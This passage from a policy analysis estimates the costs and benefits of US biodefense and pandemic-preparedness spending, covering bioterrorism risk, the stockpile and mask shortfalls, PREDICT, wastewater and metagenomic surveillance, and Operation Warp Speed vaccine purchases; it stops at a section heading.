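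The committee members' weakest argument is that this method would have made the September 11 attacks look insignificant, since multiplying many small probabilities gives a tiny number. The probability of any one detailed scenario really is tiny, and the mistake would be to ignore all the other ways terrorists could do similar damage. The argument about attackers' choices is much better, and it matters for budgets. If attackers can switch from anthrax to another weapon, a stockpile of anthrax vaccine averts fewer deaths than a fixed probability of an anthrax attack would imply.

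Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) published estimates of the risk in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. They also cite a list of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death in total. States have done far more harm. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused about 330 casualties on average, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

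Based on this record, they assume that each year there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills between tens and thousands of people and a 1% chance of one that kills between thousands and tens of thousands. If the first kind typically kills 330 people and the second 30,000, expected deaths worldwide are about 333 a year.

That leaves out attacks larger than any so far. To include them, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from the sizes of past chemical and biological terrorist attacks. They assume one attack a year and a probability of 1/√x that it kills at least x people, so an attack that kills a million or more has a 1-in-1,000 annual chance. Expected deaths then depend almost entirely on how large an attack could be. They are about 200 a year if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people, 2,000 if the limit is 1 million and 20,000 if it is 100 million.

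All of these figures are probably higher than the record supports, because the formula implies a fatal attack every year. The two lists contain only two fatal incidents, or about one every 16 years. Adjusting for this lowers the totals to roughly 10, 100 and 1,000. But the formula covers only terrorists using past technology, not wars or future attackers for whom engineering a pathogen is much easier.

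### How many deaths biodefense has to avert

At a VSL of $10 million, spending $6.69 billion a year breaks even if it prevents about 670 deaths a year. That is equivalent to preventing one attack as deadly as September 11, which killed nearly 3,000 people, every four and a half years. The $835 million spent on biodefense alone breaks even at about 84 deaths prevented a year, or one such attack every 36 years.

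The lower number applies to the whole budget only if benefits unrelated to attacks, such as better treatments for ordinary infections, justify the other $5.86 billion. If they justify only half of it, the break-even number is about 380.

These numbers are easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose an attack would kill a million Americans without biodefense, and biodefense would save half of them. The table shows how likely such an attack would have to be each year for the spending to break even, assuming the spending has no effect on any other attack.

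| Spending to justify | Deaths to avert each year | Break-even annual chance of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request, $6.69 billion | 670 | 1 in 750 |
| With half the multipurpose spending justified by other benefits, $3.77 billion | 380 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Biodefense alone, $835 million | 84 | 1 in 6,000 |

The historical record doesn't clearly support even the smallest of these budgets. Adjusted for how rarely attacks have been fatal, the formula puts the annual chance of an attack that kills at least a million people at about 1 in 16,000 worldwide. But engineered pandemics could change that conclusion. In the tournament, the experts' median forecast of extinction from an engineered pathogen implied about 43,000 expected US deaths a year, and the superforecasters' median implied 430. To justify its budget, the whole program would have to avert only 1.6% of the deaths implied by the experts'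 forecast, but more than all of those implied by the superforecasters'.

Counting only deaths also understates the damage an attack can do. The anthrax letters killed five people, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts $1.27 billion in federal biodefense money for the Postal Service between 2001 and 2005. At $10 million per life, that equals the value of more than 120 lives.

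### Overreaction or reasonable insurance

Critics see biodefense as an overreaction to a frightening but small event. Leitenberg (2019) begins *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* with the deaths Americans face from ordinary causes, including an estimated 99,000 a year from infections caught in hospitals. In *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions*, Klotz (2008) reports that the National Institutes of Health spent $1.77 billion on biodefense research in 2006 and $3.1 billion on all other infectious diseases except HIV/AIDS, which together kill about 160,000 Americans a year. Biological attacks would have to kill about 90,000 Americans in an average year for biodefense to get the same amount per expected death.

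That comparison doesn't prove that the money was misallocated, because it counts the deaths faced rather than the deaths research could prevent. The history of BioWatch is stronger evidence of overreaction. DHS deployed the network before testing it properly, then came close to spending $5.8 billion on a successor whose purpose it hadn't defined. Other wealthy countries also began preparing after 2001, but *Anthrax revisited* describes their budgets as orders of magnitude lower.

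The case for biodefense as insurance is that a future attack could do much more harm than the 2001 anthrax letters. The National Research Council's committee had a low opinion of DHS's methods, but still thought a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties. The CSBA, a defense think tank, similarly argues in *Avoiding the Plague* that biological weapons may be the most dangerous weapons terrorists could get, even though some people have exaggerated how easily terrorists could use them to cause mass casualties.

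States are a more capable threat than terrorists. At least one government had an offensive biological weapons program in most years of the 20th century, and Soviet scientists made pathogens that were more virulent and harder to treat. Replying to Klotz, Gerald Epstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that biodefense also protects national sovereignty and freedom of action. A country that can't defend itself against an epidemic is easier to threaten, even if nobody releases a pathogen. This is reasonable, but it makes the spending harder to evaluate because death counts don't include that benefit.

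The government's purchases give some support to both views. Anthrax and botulism don't spread from person to person, so they are unlikely to cause the pandemics that make the best case for insurance. Yet BioShield spent about $1.6 billion on them, compared with $940 million on smallpox, which is contagious. Similarly, BioWatch is useful mainly against a large release of a known pathogen into the air. A government worried mainly about a new contagious disease would put more into general research, hospitals and local health departments. Much of the $5.86 billion did go to these, and that spending would also help against a natural outbreak. The insurance argument is therefore most convincing for the programs least specific to bioterrorism.

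## The US stockpile and influenza program before 2020

The federal government set aside little money for natural pandemics in the first years after the anthrax letters. For fiscal 2004, Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) $50 million specifically for pandemic influenza, while federal biodefense spending was about $7 billion. After bird flu began to spread, Congress provided more than 100 times that $50 million in two votes six months apart.

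### The 2005 influenza plan

The H5N1 influenza virus killed six people in Asia in 1997. By late 2007 it had infected more than 330 people and killed over half of them, almost all after contact with sick poultry. Congress worried that the virus would change enough to spread easily between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) describes two other events that worried Congress. In October 2004, production failed at a plant that supplied half the injectable flu vaccine in the United States, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina raised doubts about whether the government was ready for any disaster.

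On November 1, 2005, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. His *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives Requesting Funds* (2005) says the money would help contain outbreaks before they spread across the world, stockpile and develop vaccines and drugs, and prepare federal, state and local authorities. Most of the request, $5 billion, was for vaccines and drugs, according to CIDRAP News' *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005). A White House fact sheet lists $251 million for detecting and containing outbreaks.

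| | Requested, Nov. 2005 ($ millions) | Enacted, Dec. 2005 ($ millions) | Enacted, June 2006 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 6,660 | 3,320 | 2,300 |
| Other departments and agencies | 477 | 470 | 0 |
| Total | 7,137 | 3,790 | 2,300 |

Congress therefore provided $6.1 billion of the $7.1 billion. Most of the other $1 billion was money that HHS wanted for fiscal 2008, and Bush asked for it again in the regular 2008 budget. In 2007 he vetoed two bills that contained pandemic flu money. The first was a war funding bill with $625 million for pandemic flu, which he vetoed because it set a timetable for leaving Iraq. Congress dropped the flu money from the replacement. The second was a regular 2008 spending bill with $764 million for HHS's pandemic flu work, which he vetoed in a fight over total spending.

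Both Congress and the president wanted to spend more on influenza, but they disagreed about other things in the same bills and about whether flu preparedness counted as an emergency. These refusals therefore do not set an upper bound on what the government would pay to prevent a death.

### What the money bought

The administration wanted to be able to produce enough vaccine for every American within six months of an outbreak. The main obstacle was that manufacturers grew flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which is slow and requires many eggs at the right time. HHS started with a $10 million contract in 2004 to guarantee eggs all year round. By May 2006 it had hired six manufacturers to plan new production capacity, with a target date of 2011.

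The longer-term solution was to grow the virus in tanks of cells, or to make the vaccine's key protein without growing the virus at all. The money increased capacity, but the switch from eggs was still incomplete when COVID-19 arrived. The *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget-In-Brief* from ASPR, the HHS office that runs the stockpile, describes BARDA as still trying to speed up the switch.

Vaccine made after an outbreak starts would arrive too late for the first wave, so the government also bought drugs and vaccine in advance. Wealthy countries commonly aimed to hold enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of their population, according to *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*. In the United States that would have been about 75 million people. *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms* reports that the Strategic National Stockpile holds millions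 of courses, mostly of oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and that a separate reserve created in 2005 was meant to hold enough H5N1 vaccine for 20 million essential workers. State health departments eventually received $550 million to prepare for a flu pandemic, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

An H1N1 virus caused the next pandemic, in 2009, so governments that had stockpiled H5N1 vaccine couldn't use it, although they did use the syringes and other equipment they had bought, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. This makes it hard to estimate how many deaths the program would avert, because a stockpiled vaccine may be worth a great deal against the expected virus and nothing against another one.

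### The masks that HHS didn't replace

The protective equipment was more useful in 2009, when the stockpile sent out 85 million N95 respirators (fitted masks that block most airborne particles) in the largest deployment in its history. Emergency funding had paid for them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives figures that add up to about 98 million.

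In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95s, another 5 million that had expired, and 30 million surgical masks. HHS estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, so the usable masks of both kinds covered about 1% of the need. The manufacturers' trade group had already asked the government to restock in 2009, and an association of state health officials did the same in a federally funded report in 2010.

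ProPublica blames the budget fights that followed the 2010 elections. The Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile, about 10% more than the year before, partly to replace supplies that had been used. Congress provided $534 million for fiscal 2012, and automatic cuts followed. If Congress had kept funding at its 2010 level until Obama left office, the stockpile would have received $321 million more.

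But HHS didn't keep asking for more. It requested only $486 million for fiscal 2013, citing the "fiscal climate". Congress provided $522 million that year, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). During the Trump administration, Congress again gave the stockpile more than the White House requested, a total of $1.93 billion rather than $1.77 billion.

The other explanation is that the government spent the money preparing for bioterrorism instead. The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021) found that Emergent's anthrax vaccine took more than 40% of the stockpile's budget from 2010 to 2018, or more than $224 million of an average $560 million a year. In 2015 the government approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95s, but five former officials told the Times that other purchases repeatedly took priority.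 Over the same period, Emergent sold the government nearly $1 billion of anthrax vaccine.

The case for buying that much vaccine was weak. Officials set the original goal of 75 million doses at a meeting after the 2001 attacks. They assumed that nobody would attack more than three cities at once, and allowed three doses for each of the 25 million people in three large cities. A later analysis for HHS found that prompt antibiotics would prevent more than 80% of serious illnesses after a large outdoor attack, and that adding the vaccine would prevent only another 4%. Emergent replied that this study didn't reflect all the research.

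Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people without treatment, and the vaccine would save 4,000 of them. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, spending $224 million a year breaks even if such an attack happens about once in 180 years. The formula for past terrorist attacks, adjusted for how rarely they have killed anyone, implies an attack this large happens about once in 5,000 years worldwide.

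Considerations other than saving lives also affected orders. Two former officials said the government once increased its order by $100 million because Emergent said it needed the sales to survive. Emergent argues that its products have no other market, so the country would lose the ability to make them if the government stopped buying. That is a real problem and helps explain the order, but it's a reason to pay to keep a factory open, rather than to buy any particular number of doses.

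Both explanations are partly right, but the bioterrorism priority better explains why HHS didn't replace the 85 million masks. If an N95 cost about $1 before the pandemic, which is a reasonable assumption, replacing them would have cost about $85 million. That is about a quarter of the $321 million the stockpile lost to budget cuts, and less than five months of spending on anthrax vaccine. HHS could have bought the masks under the caps if it had given them higher priority.

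Buying 3.5 billion masks at $1 each would have cost more than six years of the stockpile's entire budget, not counting warehouses or replacements for expired masks. Cutting back on anthrax vaccine would have covered only a small part of that cost.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) cites both the stockpile's lagging budget and its focus on influenza and deliberate threats. HHS officials told GAO that budget constraints were why the stockpile often held less than their experts recommended. But three-quarters of the nearly $5 billion HHS committed to stockpile purchases from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 money, was for smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

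Nicole Lurie, who ran the responsible office under Obama, gave CBS News a third reason. Her office wanted to develop and stockpile better, reusable masks, and expected to buy ordinary N95s on the open market at the first sign of trouble. Relying on the market made some sense for masks, which hospitals buy every day, unlike smallpox vaccine, which almost nobody except the government buys. The plan failed in 2020 because every country wanted masks at once and American buyers depended on foreign factories.

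If, as Lurie's account implies, officials thought they could get the same masks later, they also thought that stockpiling them would save hardly anyone. Their failure to restock was then a mistake about supply chains, and we can infer very little from it about the value they placed on a life. If they had expected the stockpile to save many lives, their decision would set an upper bound on what they would pay to prevent a death.

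### Aid to states and hospitals

A pandemic response also needs people to distribute masks and drugs, and hospitals with room for patients. Most of those people work for states, cities and private hospitals, and the federal government pays for part of their preparation through two grant programs. Both programs began out of alarm over bioterrorism and later shrank.

According to Greenberg (2020), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the CDC's preparedness grants to state and local health departments were cut from $939 million in 2003 to $675 million in 2020. Over the same period, the hospital program fell from $515 million to $275 million. Adjusted for inflation, the combined total fell by about half, from over $2 billion to just under $1 billion.

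Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, give lower figures for the hospital program, $498 million in 2003 and about $227 million in 2018. HHS's accounts show $265 million for 2018, so the paper's figure may include only the money that reached grant recipients. With either 2018 figure, the program lost about half its funding, before adjusting for inflation. Much of that decline happened during the budget fights. *Cuts to Public Health Infrastructure Since 2010* (2014), from Rep. DeLauro's office, puts the cut to hospital preparedness at 44% over four years, after adjusting for inflation.

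Some decline was reasonable, because some of the work, such as writing a first emergency plan, only had to be done once. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that nearly all health departments can now mobilize staff and distribute medicine in an emergency, which they couldn't do before 2001. But departments have to pay staff every year, and the same article reports that local departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008, although the recession must account for some of those.

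There is also some evidence that the money worked. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Congress added a little funding for hospitals. In an HHS study that Greenberg cites, the share of hospital administrators who said they were unprepared for a disease like Ebola fell from about 70% in 2014 to 14% in 2017. These figures reflect administrators' opinions of their own hospitals, and a handful of Ebola patients is much easier to handle than COVID-19 was.

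### The baseline for fiscal 2019 and 2020

Congress enacted the fiscal 2020 budget in December 2019, just before the world learned of COVID-19, so the amounts below show what it was willing to provide without a pandemic in progress. They come from HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* and its 2020 plan, with one exception. For the 2019 stockpile, we use the $610 million Congress enacted, while HHS lists $603.9 million because it moved $6.1 million to the CDC to cover the cost of handing over the stockpile.

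| Program | Fiscal 2019 ($ millions) | Fiscal 2020 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | 610.0 | 705.0 |
| BARDA development | 561.7 | 561.7 |
| Project BioShield | 735.0 | 735.0 |
| Pandemic influenza | 260.0 | 260.0 |
| Total | 2,166.7 | 2,261.7 |

The total is about $7 per American. The influenza line is the only one devoted entirely to natural pandemics, and it makes up about 12% of the total. BioShield existed mainly to buy defenses against attacks, though by 2020 it was also paying for Ebola vaccines and treatments. The White House had requested $620 million for the stockpile in 2020, to buy supplies including burn bandages and a smallpox drug, and Congress provided $85 million more than requested.

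These four lines cover only part of the preparedness budget, leaving out the grants to states and hospitals, most of the CDC's funding and all research at the National Institutes of Health.

### Spending per expected death

The president's proposed budget for fiscal 2017 included about $1.33 billion across all agencies for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases, roughly 10% of the $12.9 billion that Watson and Watson count as health security spending. That is about $13,000 per expected death faced if the US expects 105,000 deaths a year, or about $44,000 if it expects 30,000.

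The cost per death averted depends on how many of those deaths the program prevents:

| Share of expected deaths prevented | Cost per death averted, if 30,000 expected | Cost per death averted, if 105,000 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.4 million | $1.3 million |
| 10% | $440,000 | $130,000 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $42,000 |

Every figure in the table is below $10 million, so the program looks like good value even if it prevents only 1% of expected deaths. To break even, it has to prevent 133 deaths a year, which is 0.4% of the lower estimate of expected deaths and 0.1% of the higher one.

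Nobody has measured what share of expected deaths the program would have prevented, but 30% is hard to believe for the program as it stood in 2019. The vaccine reserve had been useless in 2009, and flu drugs don't treat coronaviruses, which cause about 36% of expected deaths in the simulations behind the higher estimate. A program that prevented 10% of influenza deaths and no coronavirus deaths would prevent 6.4% of the total, at a cost of about $200,000 per death prevented. A figure between 1% and 10% seems more plausible, since prompt antiviral treatment for millions of people should save at least some of them.

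The conclusion is less secure if the true cost was higher or the true risk was lower. Pandemic preparedness also depends on many of the programs that cover several threats. Adding $6.5 billion for them, about half of the $12.9 billion, raises the cost to between $74,000 and $260,000 per expected death. If the program prevents 1% of those deaths, each death averted costs between $7.4 million and $26 million, and the program might fail a cost-benefit test. The estimate that assumes rich countries are much better protected gives only 7,000 expected deaths a year. At that level of risk, counting only the $1.33 billion, preventing 1% of deaths costs $19 million per death averted. Preventing 10% costs $1.9 million per death averted, which still passes easily.

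Congress provided much more money once a pandemic had started. More than $6 billion was available for the response in 2009, according to GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), and the virus killed about 12,000 Americans. That is about $500,000 per death, more than ten times the amount per expected death in the 2017 proposal. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody knew at first that the 2009 pandemic would be mild.

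## Disease surveillance before and after COVID-19

Disease surveillance, or biosurveillance, is the routine collection of data that might reveal an outbreak, such as hospital reports, laboratory tests and sewage samples. Earlier warning gives governments more time to trace contacts, distribute masks and develop vaccines, but it protects people only to the extent that governments use that time.

### What a few weeks are worth

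If infections double every four days and nobody intervenes, 1,000 infections become about 38,000 in three weeks. Health workers might be able to trace and isolate the contacts of 1,000 people, but probably not of 38,000. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) argues that if governments had acted just a few weeks earlier, they might have kept COVID-19 out of many more countries or even eradicated it.

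The consortium's best example of early warning comes from Israel, which tests sewage for polio. In 2013 the tests found the virus in the town of Rahat, and health officials began mass vaccination before any child was paralyzed. But Israel knew which virus to look for and already had a vaccine.

The US, by contrast, made poor use of its early warning about COVID-19. Scientists in China sequenced the virus in January 2020, yet most US states didn't close schools until mid-March. Those two months were more warning than many surveillance proposals would add. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) warns that new detection systems could lead to the same failure unless governments also pay for response plans and staff.

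Even when containment fails, early warning can save lives by getting vaccines out sooner. Suppose a pandemic is killing 2,000 Americans a day when vaccines arrive, and getting them a day sooner would save 2,000 lives. If the annual chance of such a pandemic is 2%, each day gained averts 40 expected deaths a year, worth $400 million if the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Three weeks of extra warning are worth $8.4 billion a year if vaccines arrive three weeks sooner, $2.8 billion if they arrive one week sooner, and nothing if developers don't start work any earlier.

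### PREDICT and the search for animal viruses

The earliest possible warning would come before a virus infects people. In 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started PREDICT, a program that looked for dangerous viruses in wild animals. It cost about $207 million over ten years, according to KFF's *U.S. Government Shutting Down USAID’s Predict Program Investigating Disease Jumps From Animals*.

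PREDICT identified 1,100 viruses, aided 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people in 30 countries, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration ended pandemic early-warning program to detect coronaviruses* (2020) puts the number of viruses at 1,200, including more than 160 new coronaviruses. One of the laboratories PREDICT aided, in Wuhan, identified the virus that causes COVID-19.

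The program's second five-year term ended in September 2019, and USAID gave it a six-month extension. According to KFF's *A crucial federal program tracking dangerous diseases is shutting down*, its former director, Dennis Carroll, said the program had enthusiastic support under Presidents Bush and Obama but later "essentially collapsed".

Supporters mostly defend PREDICT for the people it trained and the laboratories it strengthened. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* credits it with transforming the prevention of diseases that spread from animals to people. The Wuhan laboratory is some evidence for this, since someone must be able to identify a new virus when patients appear.

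The case for virus hunting itself is weaker. PREDICT found more than 160 new coronaviruses, but not the one that caused the pandemic, and a list of a thousand viruses doesn't show which will infect people next. The search may also be dangerous. The consortium warns that such research could publicly identify viruses that someone might turn into weapons, and cites a plan by Carroll and others for a much larger search.

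PREDICT cost about $21 million a year, so at a value of a statistical life of $10 million, it only had to avert about two deaths a year to justify its cost. The officials who let it end probably never made that comparison, so its closure doesn't show the most they would pay to save a life.

The US also paid for ordinary disease surveillance abroad through the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort started in 2014 to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. The Obama administration committed about $1 billion over five years, using emergency money that Congress had approved for Ebola. The CDC now pays for similar work mainly from a budget line called Global Public Health Protection, which received $293.2 million from Congress in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan*.

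### Stopping viruses from reaching people

Detecting an outbreak helps only after it has begun. According to *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, international efforts, including the World Bank's Pandemic Fund, concentrate on outbreaks in people and neglect spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to humans.

*Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (Dobson et al., 2020) estimated that reducing spillover worldwide would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year. This included about $19 billion for ending the trade in wild meat in China and $1.5 billion to $10 billion for halving deforestation in places where spillover is likely. Early detection and control accounted for less than $300 million.

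They compared this with a cost of $8 trillion to $16 trillion for COVID-19. On those figures, prevention breaks even if it cuts the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points. If that chance starts at 2%, prevention would have to stop 7% to 19% of such pandemics. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the wild meat trade or deforestation contributes to the total risk, and these measures would not prevent laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks.

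### Sewage, airports and forecasting since 2020

The CDC started the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. People shed many viruses in their waste, often before they see a doctor, so sewage samples can reveal a rise in infections early. The government put more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money into the system between 2021 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026).

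The future of the CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System is uncertain. In February 2026, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* reported that the new federal budget seemed to have averted a funding crisis. But the CDC's operating plan has no separate line for wastewater, and in May a senior CDC official told the Washington Examiner that the system was running on unspent pandemic money. Public health groups have asked Congress for at least $120 million for the system for fiscal 2027 (American Society for Microbiology).

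The research organization RAND estimated that the system could produce a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19, according to the Washington Examiner. For the whole US population, that is about $500 billion, or an expected $10 billion a year if such a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. Even if RAND's estimate is ten times too high, the system would be well worth $120 million a year. Several states have also used it during recent measles outbreaks, so its benefits in a pandemic don't have to justify the whole cost.

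The CDC's other programs do have regular funding, though the amounts are small:

| CDC budget line | Fiscal 2025 ($ millions) | Fiscal 2026 ($ millions) | Requested for 2027 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Molecular Detection (genetic sequencing) | 40.0 | 43.0 | 66.0 |
| Travel and port health | 53.8 | 57.8 | 79.8 |
| Forecasting and outbreak analytics | 55.0 | 30.0 | Merged into another line |

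The forecasting line funds a data platform and a center that predicts how outbreaks will spread. The Senate had proposed $50 million for the center, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools, but Congress settled on $30 million for the whole line. For 2027 the administration wants to fold the line into the CDC's budget for modernizing health data.

The two requested increases total $45 million for a new project, Biothreat Radar, which would test for many pathogens at once, including at ports of entry. It would build on an airport program that tests arriving travelers who volunteer. More than a million had taken part by January 2026, according to the CDC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*. R&D World reports that a House committee has approved money for the project.

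The same request would cut preparedness grants to health departments from $735 million to $350 million (CDC). Those departments would have to act on most of the warnings, so the US could detect outbreaks sooner but respond to them less well.

### The Nucleic Acid Observatory

Most existing surveillance, including BioWatch and standard laboratory tests, can only find pathogens that somebody has decided to look for. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this limitation by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample.

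The Nucleic Acid Observatory would apply this method to sewage and rivers across the US. Computers would split the genetic sequences into short pieces and count how often each piece appeared in each sample. If a group of pieces grew exponentially from one sample to the next, analysts would assemble them and identify the organism they came from. This could reveal a new virus even if it matched nothing in any database.

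The consortium also proposed testing the system by having inspectors secretly add known amounts of foreign DNA or RNA to the water to see whether the operators found it. DHS never had such a realistic test for BioWatch.

The consortium priced several versions:

| Version | Sites | Setup cost | Annual running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 706 | $760 million | $700 million |
| Intermediate | 1,470 | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
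| Full | About 5,000 | $18.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

The full version would cover 328 ports of entry, 2,264 watersheds, 1,521 towns and 900 airports. Its running cost is about 240 times the CDC's 2026 budget for Advanced Molecular Detection. Sequencing supplies make up roughly 80% of that cost, because each site would collect ten samples per day, with a billion reads (short stretches of genetic code) per sample. These are rough calculations. The totals in the detailed cost table, $18.0 billion and $10.1 billion, are slightly lower than those in the summary, and both depend on a large bulk discount.

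The consortium suggests that the observatory could nearly pay for itself by catching invasive species early. That seems optimistic, because the full version costs about $12.2 billion a year with the setup cost spread over ten years. To cover that, it would have to prevent almost a quarter of the estimated $54 billion in damage that invasive species do in the US each year.

Shulman and Thornley recommend a package of measures projected to cost $320 billion over ten years, including $122 billion for the full observatory. If a much cheaper system can provide most of the warning, the package would pass a cost-benefit test more easily with that system instead, but the case for the full observatory would be weaker.

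### Cheaper designs and pilot results

IFP, a think tank, has proposed a federal system that would cost up to $100 million a year, about 1% of the full observatory's running cost. It would spend $44 million on nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, $10 million on airplane wastewater from six airports, and $26 million on samples from patients who have respiratory symptoms but test negative for known diseases. It would cost less because it would sample a few groups likely to carry a new virus early, instead of thousands of towns and rivers.

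IFP's simulations suggest that the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travelers. *Scaling the NAO’s Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that three large sequencing runs a week on municipal sewage would typically flag a virus that people shed like influenza before about 2% of the monitored population had caught it. The difference between 0.015% and 2% is about seven doublings, or four weeks if infections double every four days. The comparison is rough, because travelers and city residents don't catch a new virus at the same time.

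IFP has also proposed a military system at about $5 million per site, which it expects to improve warning by weeks to months.

Researchers have tested parts of these designs. The CASPER network collected 1,206 wastewater samples from 27 US sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Philanthropies, particularly Open Philanthropy, provided much of the money (Nucleic Acid Observatory). In a separate project with the CDC and the company Ginkgo, researchers sequenced pooled wastewater from airplanes. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that other microbes can obscure the viruses in a sample, and that this can matter more than whose waste it is.

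The pilots have been too slow for a fast pandemic. The group behind the observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, takes 14 days to turn a sample into a usable result. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million, mainly to cut that to three days (SecureBio). Again assuming that infections double every four days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when about a seventh as many people were infected. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take significantly more money, so IFP's $100 million may be too low.

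RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* gives another reason for caution. In its model, environmental sampling detected outbreaks faster than wearable sensors or monitoring of symptoms, but its advantage shrank when a disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms, because doctors would notice such a disease quickly. Environmental sampling is most useful against a virus that spreads silently for months, such as a faster-spreading version of HIV, and natural pandemics of that kind are rare.

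### What each program has to achieve

The table uses Shulman and Thornley's figure of $16 trillion for the US cost of COVID-19 to show how much each program would have to cut the annual chance of a similar pandemic to break even. It also shows how much sooner each program would have to bring vaccines to break even if that were its only benefit, using the earlier value of $400 million a year for each day sooner. The observatory's setup costs are spread over ten years.

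| Program | Cost per year | Break-even cut in annual risk (percentage points) | Break-even gain in vaccine timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | $21 million | 0.0001 | 1 hour |
| Forecasting, 2026 | $30 million | 0.0002 | 2 hours |
| Advanced Molecular Detection, 2026 | $43 million | 0.0003 | 3 hours |
| Airport and clinical sequencing proposal | $100 million | 0.0006 | 6 hours |
| Wastewater, 2027 funding appeal | $120 million | 0.0008 | 7 hours |
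| Global Public Health Protection | $293 million | 0.002 | 18 hours |
| Observatory, pilot | $776 million | 0.005 | 2 days |
| Observatory, intermediate | $3.5 billion | 0.02 | 9 days |
| Observatory, full | $12.2 billion | 0.08 | 31 days |

Surveillance usually makes pandemics smaller rather than preventing them, but the same calculation applies. If the chance of such a pandemic is 2% a year, the full observatory breaks even if it reduces the cost of each one by about 4%.

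The existing programs and the $100 million proposal have such low break-even points that they are worth funding unless they have almost no effect, which could happen if officials ignore the warnings. The full observatory is much harder to justify by earlier vaccines alone, since it would have to bring them forward by a month. It could be worthwhile if it let governments contain an outbreak completely, or if engineered viruses that spread silently are a large part of the risk. But whether it justifies the extra $12 billion a year depends on how much the cheaper systems would miss, which the pilots haven't yet shown.

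## Government spending on COVID-19 vaccines

Surveillance speeds up vaccines only if developers and factories can respond to the warning. A government can also speed up vaccines by paying for them before anyone knows whether they work, as the US did in 2020. BARDA reported spending $40 billion on COVID-19 vaccines through 2021, about 18 times what Congress had provided for the stockpile, BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together in fiscal 2020.

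### How Operation Warp Speed worked

According to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026), developing a vaccine usually takes a decade or more. Companies normally finish one stage before they pay for the next. They run small trials, then large ones, and build a factory only once they expect to have a vaccine to sell. This avoids wasting money on failures, but it is slow.

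In May 2020 the federal government started Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments, to run these stages at the same time. It backed six main vaccines, two of each of three types. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech were developing mRNA vaccines, which give cells genetic instructions for making a protein from the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used the protein itself. A flaw in one type might make both vaccines of that type fail, but probably wouldn't affect the other four.

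The government then paid for large trials of several of the vaccines. During the trials, manufacturers prepared factories and began making doses, which they would have to throw away if the results were bad.

The last part was a promise to buy doses. In summer 2020 the government ordered 100 million from Pfizer-BioNTech at $19.50 each and 100 million from Moderna at $15.25. Pfizer took on more risk than Moderna, because it accepted no federal money for development and would be paid only if it delivered an authorized vaccine, while Moderna also received federal money for its trials. By the end of August, the government had committed roughly $11 billion to the six vaccines.

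US regulators authorized both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorized the other two.

### Why paying for likely failures made sense

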